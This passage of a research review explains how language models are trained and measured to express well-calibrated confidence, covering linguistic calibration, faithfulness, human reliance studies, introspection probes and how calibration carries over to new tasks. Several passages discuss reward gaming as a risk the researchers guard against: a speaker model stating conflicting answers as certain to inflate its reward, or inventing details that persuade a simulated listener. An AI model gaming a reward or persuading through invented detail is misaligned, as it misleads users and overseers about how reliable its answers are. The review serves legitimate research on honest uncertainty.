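This definition makes calibration depend on both the model and the reader. If one reader takes "likely" to mean 60% and another 85%, the same note can be calibrated for the first and misleading for the second. The definition also fits how people use forecasts. A doctor who gives condition A a 60% chance can weigh the harms of treating for A against those of treating for B, and will estimate those harms correctly on average if the forecasts are calibrated.

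Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B in two stages, using TriviaQA questions that they had turned into requests for a paragraph on the topic.

The first stage, summary distillation, teaches Llama to include statements of confidence. Before this training, Llama writes many paragraphs for each request, and a larger model summarises them in one paragraph, stating its confidence in each claim according to how often the claim appears. If 90% of the paragraphs name the band Alt-J and 5% name Blur, the summary gives Alt-J about 90% confidence. Llama then learns to write such summaries directly. At this point, its stated confidence reflects how consistently it makes a claim, whether or not the claim is true.

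The second stage introduces the correct answers through reinforcement learning. The model writes a paragraph, and a simulated reader uses it to forecast the answer to the original question. The reward, a proper scoring rule, is the logarithm of the probability the reader assigned to the right answer. A forecast of 75% for the right answer earns −0.29, and a forecast of 10% earns −2.30. When the model is unsure, it does better by naming several possible answers with suitable probabilities than by committing to one.

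Running a large model as the reader for every training example would be expensive, so the researchers trained two smaller models to imitate one. The first lists every answer to the question that the paragraph mentions, and the second gives each a probability. Because the second model judges each answer separately, the probabilities may total more than 100%. The speaker could then raise its reward by presenting several conflicting answers as certain. To prevent this, the researchers subtract a penalty of

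$$\lambda\,\Bigl|\,1 - \sum_{y'} f(x,z)_{y'}\Bigr|.$$

If the probabilities add up to 100%, raising them all by 1% increases the logarithm by about 0.01 and adds a penalty of $0.01\lambda$, so the penalty exceeds the gain as long as $\lambda$ is greater than 1.

Band and colleagues compared this model with a version of Llama trained on the same questions to include the right answer, with no reward for expressing doubt. The calibrated model's readers had a much lower ECE, and their forecasts were about as accurate or more so. This held on TriviaQA with both human and simulated readers, whose forecasts agreed closely. It also held on three other question sets, including biomedical questions, though only simulated readers judged those. Reinforcement learning improved calibration and accuracy over summary distillation alone. Readers' ECE was similar for the calibrated model and GPT-4, even though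 GPT-4 was far more accurate.

The model's confidence in individual claims was also better calibrated than the baseline's when it wrote biographies of 500 people from Wikipedia, though it had never trained on biographies. Its claims were more often true, partly because they were vaguer. In a biography of the Formula One designer Rory Byrne, the baseline stated without hedging that he had joined the Williams team in 1981, which is false. The calibrated model gave 75% confidence to the claim that he had worked for teams like Ferrari and McLaren. It was also "uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland", but he was born in South Africa.

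The model mostly wrote percentages, which people and simulated readers are likely to interpret in the same way. Their close agreement is therefore weaker evidence that they interpret words such as "probably" alike. LACIE's human study tested a wider range of cues but involved only five people.

### Matching the model's internal confidence

Some researchers want the model's wording to match its internal confidence instead of a listener's needs. They call this faithful calibration, and usually estimate internal confidence from how often the model's answers agree when it is asked the same question repeatedly. The two goals coincide when the model's answers are as accurate as they are consistent, but conflict when it keeps giving the same wrong answer.

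For example, suppose a model answers "Sydney" in nine out of ten samples when asked for the capital of Australia. "I'm almost certain it's Sydney" is faithful to the model's 90% internal confidence, but the capital is Canberra. Now suppose the model gives its most common answer 90% of the time on each of 100 questions, and that answer is right on only 60 of them. It can't satisfy both goals:

| Wording | What the reader concludes | Faithful to the model | Calibrated for the reader |
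|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm almost certain" | 90% chance of being right | Yes | No |
| "It's somewhat more likely than not" | 60% chance of being right | No | Yes |

A reward for faithfulness favours the first wording, while a reward based on the reader's forecasts favours the second. The faithfulness reward still has the practical advantage that researchers can compute it for questions with no answer key.

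Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) at Yale and Google trained models for faithfulness in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. The models write a numerical confidence after each sentence. The main part of the reward depends on how closely these numbers match the models' internal confidence, and smaller parts reward correctness, agreement between confidence and correctness, and format. They trained the models with GRPO on 2,000 PopQA questions.

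Metacognitive feedback adds a second judgement. The model predicts what share of its own confidence scores will prove faithful, and the researchers compare this with the actual share:

$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{predicted}} - F_{\text{actual}})^2.$$

Suppose a response has four sentences and three of the confidences are close enough to the internal ones, so the actual share is 0.75. If the model predicted 0.5, $Z$ is 0.94. If it predicted 0, $Z$ is 0.44.

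When a response is more faithful than its group's average, the researchers multiply the faithfulness part of its training signal by $1 + Z$. In the example, the multiplier is 1.94 or 1.44. Among these responses, training therefore favours those whose faithfulness the model predicted well.

The next table gives averages over ten question sets. The faithfulness score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means stated and internal confidence match perfectly. The Brier score compares internal confidence with correctness.

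| | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, metacognitive feedback | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

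With the feedback, Qwen3-8B scored above 0.8 on all ten sets. Without it, the model scored 0.75 on PopQA but as little as 0.20 on the others. For Llama, adding the feedback raised faithfulness from 0.77 to 0.84 but worsened the Brier score from 0.20 to 0.26. Llama's statements matched its internal confidence better, but that confidence predicted less well whether its answers were right.

A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then replaces the numbers with hedges that suit the context. The rewritten text was about as faithful as the numbers. Developers can change the hedging style without repeating the reinforcement learning. Human raters preferred these hedges to those of an earlier fine-tuning method in 95% to 98% of comparisons on diversity, naturalness, helpfulness and suitability. The raters judged only the hedges, so their ratings don't show whether the hedges would lead people to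 accept more right answers or fewer wrong ones.

### What people do with faithful hedges

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) measured acceptance directly, without training a model. In their puzzle, a person describes a piece and an AI worker finds and places it, but the person can't see which piece it chose. The researchers showed 210 participants recorded moves by GPT-4.1 and varied the worker's message. In one version, they used the known solution to add hedges to the messages for about half of the wrong moves. In another, they added the same hedges whenever GPT-4.1's reported uncertainty was high.

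| Worker's message | Accepted wrong moves | Accepted right moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 79% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| Description, with hedges on known wrong moves | 36% | 74% |
| Description, with hedges from the model's uncertainty | 50% | 60% |

The description alone produced about half of the improvement from 78% to 36%. Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty reflected it faithfully, but compared with the description alone, they cut acceptance of right moves by more than 18 percentage points and acceptance of wrong moves by 7.

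This is close to a worst case for faithful hedging because GPT-4.1's reported confidence was no better than chance on the moves used in the human study (AUROC 0.5, compared with 0.65 over all recorded moves). In a related test, adding similar-looking pieces to the board raised the error rate from 19% to 50%, while reported uncertainty hardly changed. The model often shifted its belief to a similar piece and remained almost as confident.

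Faithful wording passes on whatever information a model has about its own accuracy. The model had almost none for the puzzle moves, but faithful wording can help when internal confidence is more informative. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025) found that adjusting explanations to reflect models' internal confidence brought people's confidence closer to the models'. The adjustment also narrowed the gap between how well people and models could tell right answers from wrong ones.

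### Learning the habits of one simulated listener

The main objection to listener-based training is that the speaker may learn only what convinces one particular model. This objection applies especially to LACIE, which used the same Mistral 7B listener for its training labels and its automatic test scores. A speaker that had learned only this listener's quirks would still score well on the automatic tests. Only the human study and the TruthfulQA test provide independent evidence.

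The speaker could also learn bad habits from the listener's weaknesses. LACIE grades only the short answer, so it rewards an invented detail that persuades the listener to accept a right answer. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) similarly warns that, in persuasion research, training against a simulated person that doesn't behave like a human can systematically favour the wrong strategies.

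Simulated listeners can differ greatly from people. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, compared several models with the human participants in an earlier experiment, Rel-A.I. Participants saw the beginning of an AI's answer and said whether they would rely on the finished answer or look it up themselves. The table gives the share who chose to rely on the answer when its wording expressed strong, moderate or weak certainty, averaged over five subject areas.

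| | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87% | 54% | 9% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 14% | 1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 93% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | 13% | 0% |

Mistral 7B's rates differed from people's by 38 percentage points on average. Always predicting the overall human average would have given an error of 27 points. The best model Wang and Hu tested, Mistral Small, was still off by 22.5 points, even when they used its probabilities instead of single decisions.

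LACIE partly compensates for these errors by setting its threshold at the listener's median, so a listener that is too suspicious still accepts about half of the training responses. LACIE depends mainly on the listener ranking responses as people would. Mistral 7B's rates had a rank correlation of 0.61 with people's, where 1 would mean the same order. The much larger Qwen2.5-72B reached 0.87, despite an average error of 31 points. Wang and Hu also used a different task and the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B, so their results show that the risk is real but don't measure how much it affected LACIE.

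Band and colleagues' reward uses the reader's actual probabilities, so a reader that ranks answers correctly by likelihood but gives them the wrong probabilities would train the speaker to express the wrong confidence. They reduce this risk by penalising the speaker for moving too far from its first-stage version, and by testing it with readers not used in training. The simulated reader also has little to interpret when the speaker gives percentages. A speaker trained to express confidence only in words would depend more on a realistic reader.

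Newer methods allow for more than one kind of listener. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) represents a phrase by the range of probabilities it might convey, instead of a single number. It adjusts that range to match how often such statements are true, then has a language model rewrite the text to fit. *Direct Preference Optimization for Adaptive Concept-based Explanations* (2025) updates the speaker and the listener in turn and simulates listeners with different preferences. The method trains explanations of an image classifier's decisions, so the paper doesn't show whether it would also improve expressed confidence.

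The objection mostly doesn't apply when the real listener is another model. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), language models worked together to solve mazes by exchanging suggested moves or probabilities. The researchers left the language models unchanged and trained small networks on 100 mazes to correct the stated probabilities, then tested the networks on 30 others. The correction improved calibration for all four models tested, including GPT-5, and made the probabilities useful to the partner.

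### Listeners who learn

Unlike a fixed simulated listener, people can also adapt to a speaker. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI was right, based on its stated confidence, and told them after each of 50 trials whether they had judged correctly. The AI was right half the time in every condition, but its confidence was well centred, too high, too low or reversed (higher on wrong answers), depending on the condition.

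| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Well centred | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

With feedback, people learned to correct for confidence that was consistently too high or too low, and by the end they did about as well as those who had seen well-centred confidence. The reversed signal was much harder to learn, and 44% of the people who saw it failed. So for users who get regular feedback, how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones may matter more than whether the numbers are exact. However, the experiment made the correction easy, because the AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal judge would have been correct 97% of the time.

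Most people who ask a chatbot an unfamiliar question don't find out straight away whether the answer was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested people's reliance on unhelpful models with and without feedback. By the final trials without feedback, the models still changed participants' minds 89% of the time when they had started with low confidence, and 44% of the time when they had started with high confidence. With feedback, the high-confidence figure fell to 21%.

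## What trained confidence measures

People can learn to correct for a model's confidence as long as the relation between its confidence and its accuracy stays the same. Whether it does depends on what the model bases its confidence on. Training pushes a model's confidence towards its accuracy but doesn't determine what information the model uses. The model might detect whether its answer is true. It might use its output consistency, how concentrated its probability is on one answer, right or wrong. Or it might have learned how often it gets that kind of question right.

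Suppose a model gets 60% of four-option questions about eye disease right. On one question it gives the right option a probability of 97% and each of the others 1%. On another it gives 97% to a wrong option, and would pick that option nearly every time if asked repeatedly. On a third it gives each option 25%.

| | Probability of the right option | Output consistency | Usual accuracy on the topic |
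|---|---|---|---|
| Settled on the right option | 97% | 0.88 | 60% |
| Settled on a wrong option | 1% | 0.88 | 60% |
| Undecided | 25% | 0 | 60% |

Only a model that detects the truth would be more confident on the first question than on the second. A model that uses output consistency would be equally confident on both, and one that has learned only the topic's difficulty would be equally confident on all three.

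Confidence can be calibrated whether it is based on topic difficulty, output consistency or the truth of the answer, so a low ECE doesn't show which one a model uses. Kapoor and colleagues' experiment with swapped answers showed that topic difficulty explains much, but not all, of a trained predictor's success. It didn't show whether the rest came from the truth of the answer or from output consistency.

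### Accuracy near the training questions, consistency elsewhere

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer trained ten open models, with 3 to 14 billion weights, to predict their own accuracy. They used multiple-choice questions, which the models answered without written reasoning, so they could read the probability of each option directly instead of estimating it from samples. A model's accuracy on a question is the probability it gives to the right option. Its output consistency is

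$$1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log M}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j \log p_j,$$

where $M$ is the number of options and $p_j$ is the probability of option $j$. The entropy $H(p)$ measures how widely the probability spreads. Consistency is 1 when all the probability is on one option and 0 when every option is equally likely.

The five dataset variants were MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) with four and with ten options, MedMCQA (medical questions) with four options, and generated arithmetic problems with four and with ten options. The researchers kept whole topics out of training and used them for testing. These were history, philosophy and computer science from MMLU-Pro; ophthalmology, physiology and skin disease from MedMCQA; and multiplication by a single-digit number from the arithmetic problems.

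Each model predicted its accuracy from the question and options, before answering. A linear probe on the last layer made the prediction. The researchers trained the probe together with LoRA weights to reduce the squared error. The original model supplied the answers, so the training couldn't change them.

Before training, the researchers asked the models to write their confidence as a percentage. The correlation between these percentages and accuracy on the held-out topics averaged 0.04, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. After training, the researchers read confidence from a probe instead. The correlation averaged 0.73, and every model improved on every dataset. Some of the increase may come from using a probe rather than from the training.

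The average combines cases where confidence tracked output consistency more closely than accuracy with cases where it did the reverse. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained on MedMCQA, its confidence on the held-out medical topics correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. When it was trained on four-option arithmetic, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy.

On the medical questions, a plot of confidence against accuracy forms a U. Confidence was high where the model nearly always chose the right option, lower where accuracy was intermediate, and high again on many questions where accuracy was close to zero, because the model consistently chose the same wrong option. The model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for guessing, although its actual accuracy was lower than that on many questions. Most of the ten models showed the same shape on MMLU-Pro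 and MedMCQA. Averaged over the models, confidence's correlation with consistency was 0.12 higher than its correlation with accuracy on those two benchmarks, but 0.27 lower on arithmetic.

The researchers suspected that the difference lay in how closely the test questions resembled the training questions. Multiplying by one digit is much like the other arithmetic in the training set, while ophthalmology is a separate topic from surgery or psychiatry. They therefore tested every model on all five datasets. Models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. Models trained on science or medicine tracked consistency everywhere, including on arithmetic. So a model tracks its accuracy on arithmetic only if it has trained on similar questions.

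The same pattern appeared for individual questions. The researchers measured how far each of 38,581 test questions lay from its 100 nearest training questions, using an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that are close together when the texts are similar. The greater the distance, the more closely confidence matched consistency rather than accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so distance accounts for about a quarter of the variation. The experiment didn't vary distance separately from subject, so some other difference between arithmetic and medicine could contribute.

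Confidence tracked consistency first, and the correlation between them peaked early in training and then stayed steady. On science and medicine, the models later learned their accuracy on individual training questions almost perfectly, but this never carried over to the held-out topics. On arithmetic, confidence came to track accuracy more than consistency within a few training steps, on both the training and the held-out problems.

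A probe on the last layer might track consistency simply because the network computes its answer probabilities from that layer. To check, Yax and colleagues retrained all the models with the probe in the middle of the network. The average correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55, but consistency tracking on science and medicine was as strong as before. Accuracy tracking on arithmetic nearly disappeared, with its lead over consistency falling from 0.27 to 0.02. Consistency information is therefore available well before the output, while accuracy tracking seems to need the later layers.

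The researchers compare consistency tracking to first-person knowledge, in which a model reads its own state. They compare accuracy tracking to third-person knowledge, which an observer could gain by watching the model answer similar questions. On this view, the model's confidence reflects its record on familiar questions and the consistency of its answers on unfamiliar ones, rather than direct detection of truth. This view is plausible but unproven. In arithmetic, for example, the added weights might have learned to do some of the sums, which would also reveal where the original model was wrong.

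The study covers only fairly small models compressed to 4-bit precision. Because the models gave their confidence before answering and without reasoning, the results don't show what a model could learn by checking a finished answer. In a related result, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that the confidence models state in words or numbers agreed better with whether they committed to an answer or opted out than with whether the answer was right.

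### Predicting a model's errors from outside

Confidence based on consistency fails on errors that a model repeats every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that these errors stay as common or become more common as models get larger, and that four standard detection methods all detected them poorly. Adding a probe on a second model's hidden states improved detection, so a second model can provide information about these errors that the first model's own signals lack.

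This raises the question of whether a model has privileged access to its own errors, meaning information about them that an observer with the same text can't get. Xiao and colleagues tested how well an observer can predict a model's errors without it. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on eight models' graded answers to MMLU questions and compared this shared predictor with copies that were each trained on a single model's answers. The last two models in the table were not among the eight.

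| Model that gave the answers | Trained on that model: AUROC | Trained on that model: ECE | Shared predictor: AUROC | Shared predictor: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.835 | 0.035 | 0.867 | 0.021 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.857 | 0.017 | 0.890 | 0.023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.811 | 0.037 | 0.865 | 0.029 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.853 | 0.026 | 0.876 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.876 | 0.022 | 0.877 | 0.029 |

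In the first row, Qwen3-8B predicted its own errors better after training on eight models' answers than after training on its own answers alone. The shared predictor was also better at judging database queries written by two models, so its advantage isn't limited to exam questions.

The shared predictor was trained on eight times as many graded answers as each of the others, which may explain much of its lead. But extra data from other models could help only if correctness is largely predictable in the same way for all of them. Two other results support this. The models' accuracies had a standard deviation below five percentage points in ten MMLU subjects, and removing the answering model's name from a version of the predictor given the question and the chosen option lowered AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847.

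An observer can therefore match a model in practice, but the model's hidden states might still contain private information. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) explain why ordinary tests would miss it. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's hidden states or another model's. The three main models had 7 to 9 billion weights. On full test sets, using a model's own states gave a clear advantage for only one of the three models on factual questions, and for none of them in mathematics.

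However, any two of these models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. A probe on Gemma's hidden states could therefore predict Llama's success fairly well just by detecting whether Gemma would answer correctly. To account for this, the researchers tested the same probes, without retraining, only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

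On those factual questions, a model's own hidden states were a better predictor than other models' hidden states in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The advantage was small, at 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC on TriviaQA and HotpotQA in a later comparison that added the larger Qwen3-32B. It was absent in the early layers and grew from about the tenth to fifteenth layer onwards, which would be consistent with a signal that comes from the model's attempt to recall the fact. In mathematics, other models' hidden states did as well or better at almost every layer.

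This is the best direct evidence that models have privileged access to their own errors. The contrast between facts and mathematics makes sense, since two models may have memorised different facts, while a hard mathematics problem is hard for both. But choosing questions on which the models disagree puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, because any signal it takes from the other model's chances of success now predicts the wrong outcome. The gap therefore shows that the hidden states contain information specific to each model, but not that a model would predict its own errors better than an observer would in ordinary use. The researchers found this signal with probes, and the model itself may not use it when it states a confidence.

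A model has more to evaluate once it has finished an answer. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer TriviaQA questions, state its confidence, and later judge whether each answer was correct. It judged 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones to be correct. Token probabilities were no better than chance at predicting which wrong answers it would reject (AUROC 0.48). Stated confidence predicted this with an AUROC of 0.74, and a probe on the hidden state at the line break after the answer reached at least 0.89.

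The hidden state at the line break also affects the model's judgement of its answer. Scrambling the answer in the input almost eliminated the model's ability to detect errors, and restoring the original hidden state at the line break alone recovered about 74% of that ability. The model therefore seems to assess its answer a second time, separately from the probabilities that produced it, and its stated confidence conveys only part of that assessment.

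Most of these figures concern how the model will assess its answer, though, and it still accepted two-thirds of its errors. When the model changed a wrong answer, the probe only weakly predicted whether the new answer would be right (AUROC 0.61). Kumaran and colleagues also didn't test whether another model, given the same question and answer, would detect the errors equally well.

### What would count as self-knowledge

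*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes that comparison as a general standard. If a model has privileged access to its state, it should report on that state better than another model given the same text. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept this condition but argue that the report must also come from a second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own representations, such as "my answer was a guess".

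They argue that everything a language model does depends on its hidden states. A model uses its hidden states to classify a film review as positive, but nobody considers this introspection. A simple rule could also print "my activations were altered" whenever a number inside the network got too large. Its reports would be accurate and depend on the internal state, but the rule would not represent that state as its own.

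Singh and colleagues then re-examined experiments that seemed to show self-knowledge. In some, models had learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' hidden states. One label described whether a model would favour its own knowledge or a false statement in the prompt, such as that Rome is the capital of France. A simple classifier that saw only the two names, "France" and "Rome", predicted these labels at least as well as the models had, so the models could have succeeded without any access to their hidden states.

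*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) provides stronger evidence, because models can't pass its test using the prompt alone. Researchers added a pattern representing a concept to the internal activity of Claude models, then asked the models whether they detected an injected thought. They sometimes did, and the paper concludes that the models have a limited, functional form of introspective awareness.

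Singh and colleagues repeated the test on open models and added a condition in which nothing was injected but the prompt said the model was obsessed with the concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B could distinguish injections from normal trials, but they often reported injections in the obsession condition too. They still couldn't distinguish injections from obsession prompts when the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third choice. The models may have detected only that something was unusual. The researchers conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, not that models lack the ability.

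By these standards, confidence that tracks a model's consistency might count as privileged access, if other models can't predict how consistent its answers are. It would not show second-order computation, because a probe can measure how concentrated the probabilities are without representing them as the model's beliefs. For someone who only wants reliable confidence, privileged access matters more, because it determines whether asking the model is better than asking another one.

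Studies of whether models can predict their own behaviour have produced conflicting results. In *Looking Inward* (2024), a model trained on its own behaviour predicted that behaviour better than a second model trained on the same facts. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own decisions helped predict their behaviour, more so than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. But *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared models' predictions with their behaviour on nine tests, such as whether they would give in to pushback, and found that other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. Fine-tuning a model on a record of its own behaviour improved only narrow predictions, and it changed the behaviour the model was supposed to predict.

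*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) may help explain the disagreement. It found that models learned a behaviour in training well before they could report it accurately, and that accurate reports then shared an internal cause with the behaviour. If so, the same model could fail or pass a test of self-report depending on how long it had trained. But even a model that could perfectly predict its own answers would not thereby know which of them were wrong.

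### How models decide between answering and abstaining

A model can also have useful information about its uncertainty and fail to act on it. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu et al., 2026) traces how this happens in ten models from five families, each with 3 to 14 billion weights. It uses three kinds of unanswerable questions: questions with no known answer, questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and multi-step questions with a necessary document removed.

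The researchers calculated a margin by taking the model's highest score for a first token that begins an answer and subtracting its highest score for one that begins an abstention, such as "I don't know". A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. The margin's sign matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models had information about which questions they should decline. But the margin was also positive on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

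To find where the decision comes from, the researchers examined each layer's attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and its MLP, a sub-network that processes that information. They gave each of these parts an adjustable gate and trained the gates to make the margin better separate the two kinds of question. They then applied pressure to open every gate and, in a separate run, to close them all. The parts whose gates resisted this pressure form what they call the commit-abstain circuit. It contained between 2.0% and 11.8% of the parts, with a median of 5.2%.

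The parts of the network that favour answering tend to come earlier than the parts that favour abstaining. Even when a model abstained, its margin in favour of answering rose through the first 80% of the layers and then dropped sharply. When it answered an unanswerable question, the drop came later and was too small to make it abstain.

Nguyen and colleagues tested these roles by strengthening each group of parts. Making the answering parts ten times stronger almost eliminated abstentions on answerable questions. Strengthening the abstaining parts had less effect. Making them up to three times stronger cut answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it also raised needless abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even with these parts a thousand times stronger, the model still answered many unanswerable questions.

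Removing the abstaining parts made the models answer more often, as expected. Unexpectedly, removing the answering parts did too, and it made the margin much worse at separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The answering parts evidently carry much of the information about whether a question has an answer, in addition to pushing the model to respond.

The model loses some of this information when it adds up all the contributions. A small network trained to read the circuit's parts separately and decide whether to abstain made the right decision 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the models' own margins, and cut needless abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. The same kind of network was right only 69.4% of the time when it read randomly chosen parts from outside the circuit. A detector that read whole hidden states reached 79.2%, so focusing on the circuit added about two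 points. The result fits the hidden-state analysis in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, which suggested that confidence training makes better use of a signal the model already has.

Nguyen and colleagues studied ordinary instruction-tuned models, and nobody has yet shown whether abstention training strengthens the late parts of the model that favour abstaining, weakens the early push to answer, or does something else. Their account also covers only unanswerable questions. When a model has settled on a wrong answer to an ordinary question, the later layers may have no signal in favour of abstaining to act on.

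## How far the training carries over to new tasks

People will mostly ask a trained model about things that its training set did not cover. Researchers call this difference between the training questions and later ones a distribution shift. The later questions may cover a new subject or be unanswerable for a new reason. Developers may also have changed the model since its confidence training, or given it tasks that take many steps. Each of these changes can affect calibration and discrimination differently.

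### New subjects

In the early studies by Anthropic and by Kapoor and colleagues, discrimination carried over to new subjects better than calibration did. RLCR's calibration error on unfamiliar question sets was still large.

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, tried to make calibration carry over better by having the model state its confidence twice. The first number comes before any reasoning and estimates how often the model solves this problem. The second comes after the answer and estimates whether that particular answer is right. If 6 of 10 responses to a problem are right, the first number's target is 60% in all ten. The second number's target is 100% in the six right responses and 0% in the other four. The reward for a response is

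$$R = z + f + \bigl[1-(c_1-s)^2\bigr] + \bigl[1-(c_2-z)^2\bigr],$$

where $z$ is the answer's grade, $f$ is 1 for correct formatting, $s$ is the share of right responses to the problem, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the two confidences.

The first number tends to be similar in every response to the same problem, so its reward hardly varies within a GRPO group, and the other rewards would outweigh it. The researchers therefore train only the first number before adding the other rewards.

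The researchers trained two Cohere models, with 7 and 30 billion weights, on 30,000 mathematics problems and tested them on GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science questions), TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The table compares CALIBER's second number with results from the researchers' own rerun of RLCR on the same models and data.

| | CALIBER accuracy | ECE before | ECE, RLCR | ECE, CALIBER | AUROC before | AUROC, RLCR | AUROC, CALIBER |
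|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 78.0% | 0.208 | 0.092 | 0.028 | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.806 |
| 7B, GPQA | 38.2% | 0.419 | 0.149 | 0.093 | 0.584 | 0.601 | 0.585 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 63.0% | 0.276 | 0.161 | 0.082 | 0.763 | 0.814 | 0.809 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 5.0% | 0.720 | 0.546 | 0.296 | 0.592 | 0.655 | 0.669 |
| 30B, mathematics | 81.7% | 0.137 | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.609 | 0.807 | 0.797 |
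| 30B, GPQA | 58.0% | 0.248 | 0.130 | 0.025 | 0.626 | 0.618 | 0.731 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 57.0% | 0.298 | 0.144 | 0.111 | 0.597 | 0.808 | 0.857 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 4.9% | 0.887 | 0.437 | 0.399 | 0.583 | 0.670 | 0.673 |

Discrimination carried over fully to TriviaQA, where AUROC was at least as high as in mathematics. Calibration carried over fairly well, with ECE still about 0.1. On GPQA, the larger model retained both. The smaller model remained reasonably calibrated, with confidence about right on average, but its AUROC was no better than before training, and its confidence hardly helped to identify wrong answers. Its Brier score on GPQA was 0.246, slightly worse than the 0.236 it would have got by giving its overall accuracy, 38.2%, as its confidence on every question.

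SimpleQA was the hardest shift. The models answered only about 5% of its questions correctly, while the ECE implies that CALIBER's average confidence was at least 25% in the smaller model and 35% in the larger one. This is much better than the original models, which were nearly certain of most answers, but it would still badly mislead a user. In the larger model, a rerun of DCPO was slightly better calibrated than CALIBER, with an ECE of 0.374, but had a lower AUROC. The models probably remained overconfident because they were trained on mathematics they could mostly solve, and never on a subject in which they nearly always fail.

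Finlay and colleagues tested whether the targets mattered by swapping them, training the first number on single grades and the second on success rates. The swap made little difference to the smaller model on mathematics, but it raised ECE in both models on all three unfamiliar datasets. For the larger model on TriviaQA, ECE rose from 0.111 to 0.256. The swapped version also used a different training schedule, with a correctness reward from the start, so the targets may not explain the whole gap.

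Finlay and colleagues suggest that training the model to give the first number, before it reasons, teaches it to notice signs of difficulty in the question, such as its subject and format. They haven't tested this directly, but it fits the small changes between the two numbers. On unfamiliar questions, the smaller model raised its confidence by an average of 5 points after a right answer and lowered it by 4 after a wrong one, so most of its final confidence was set before it reasoned.

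Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, use a separate network to estimate confidence instead of having the model do it. Their method, CoCal, trains the model with an ordinary correctness reward and saves the hidden states and grade of every response. A small companion network then learns to predict whether a response is right from these records, which include the model's early failures as well as its later successes and are used in the order the model produced them.

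The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and its companion network on about 40,000 mathematics problems, then tested them on five sets of mathematics problems and five sets of factual questions. For comparison, they trained a second network of the same kind only on new responses from the finished model. The ECE figures below come from versions of both networks trained on success rates, and the AUROC figures come from versions trained on single grades.

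| | Mathematics: ECE | Factual: ECE | Mathematics: AUROC | Factual: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.129 | 0.322 | 0.904 | 0.739 |
| RLCR | 0.105 | 0.354 | 0.857 | 0.666 |
| DCPO | 0.139 | 0.483 | 0.831 | 0.624 |
| Network trained on the finished model | 0.120 | 0.176 | 0.872 | 0.667 |
| CoCal | 0.103 | 0.104 | 0.896 | 0.726 |

CoCal's calibration error stayed the same, but its discrimination fell sharply, as did every other method's. This reverses the pattern in the early studies. Asking the model ten times separated right from wrong factual answers slightly better than CoCal did, but its estimates were far more overconfident and it took about nine times as long.

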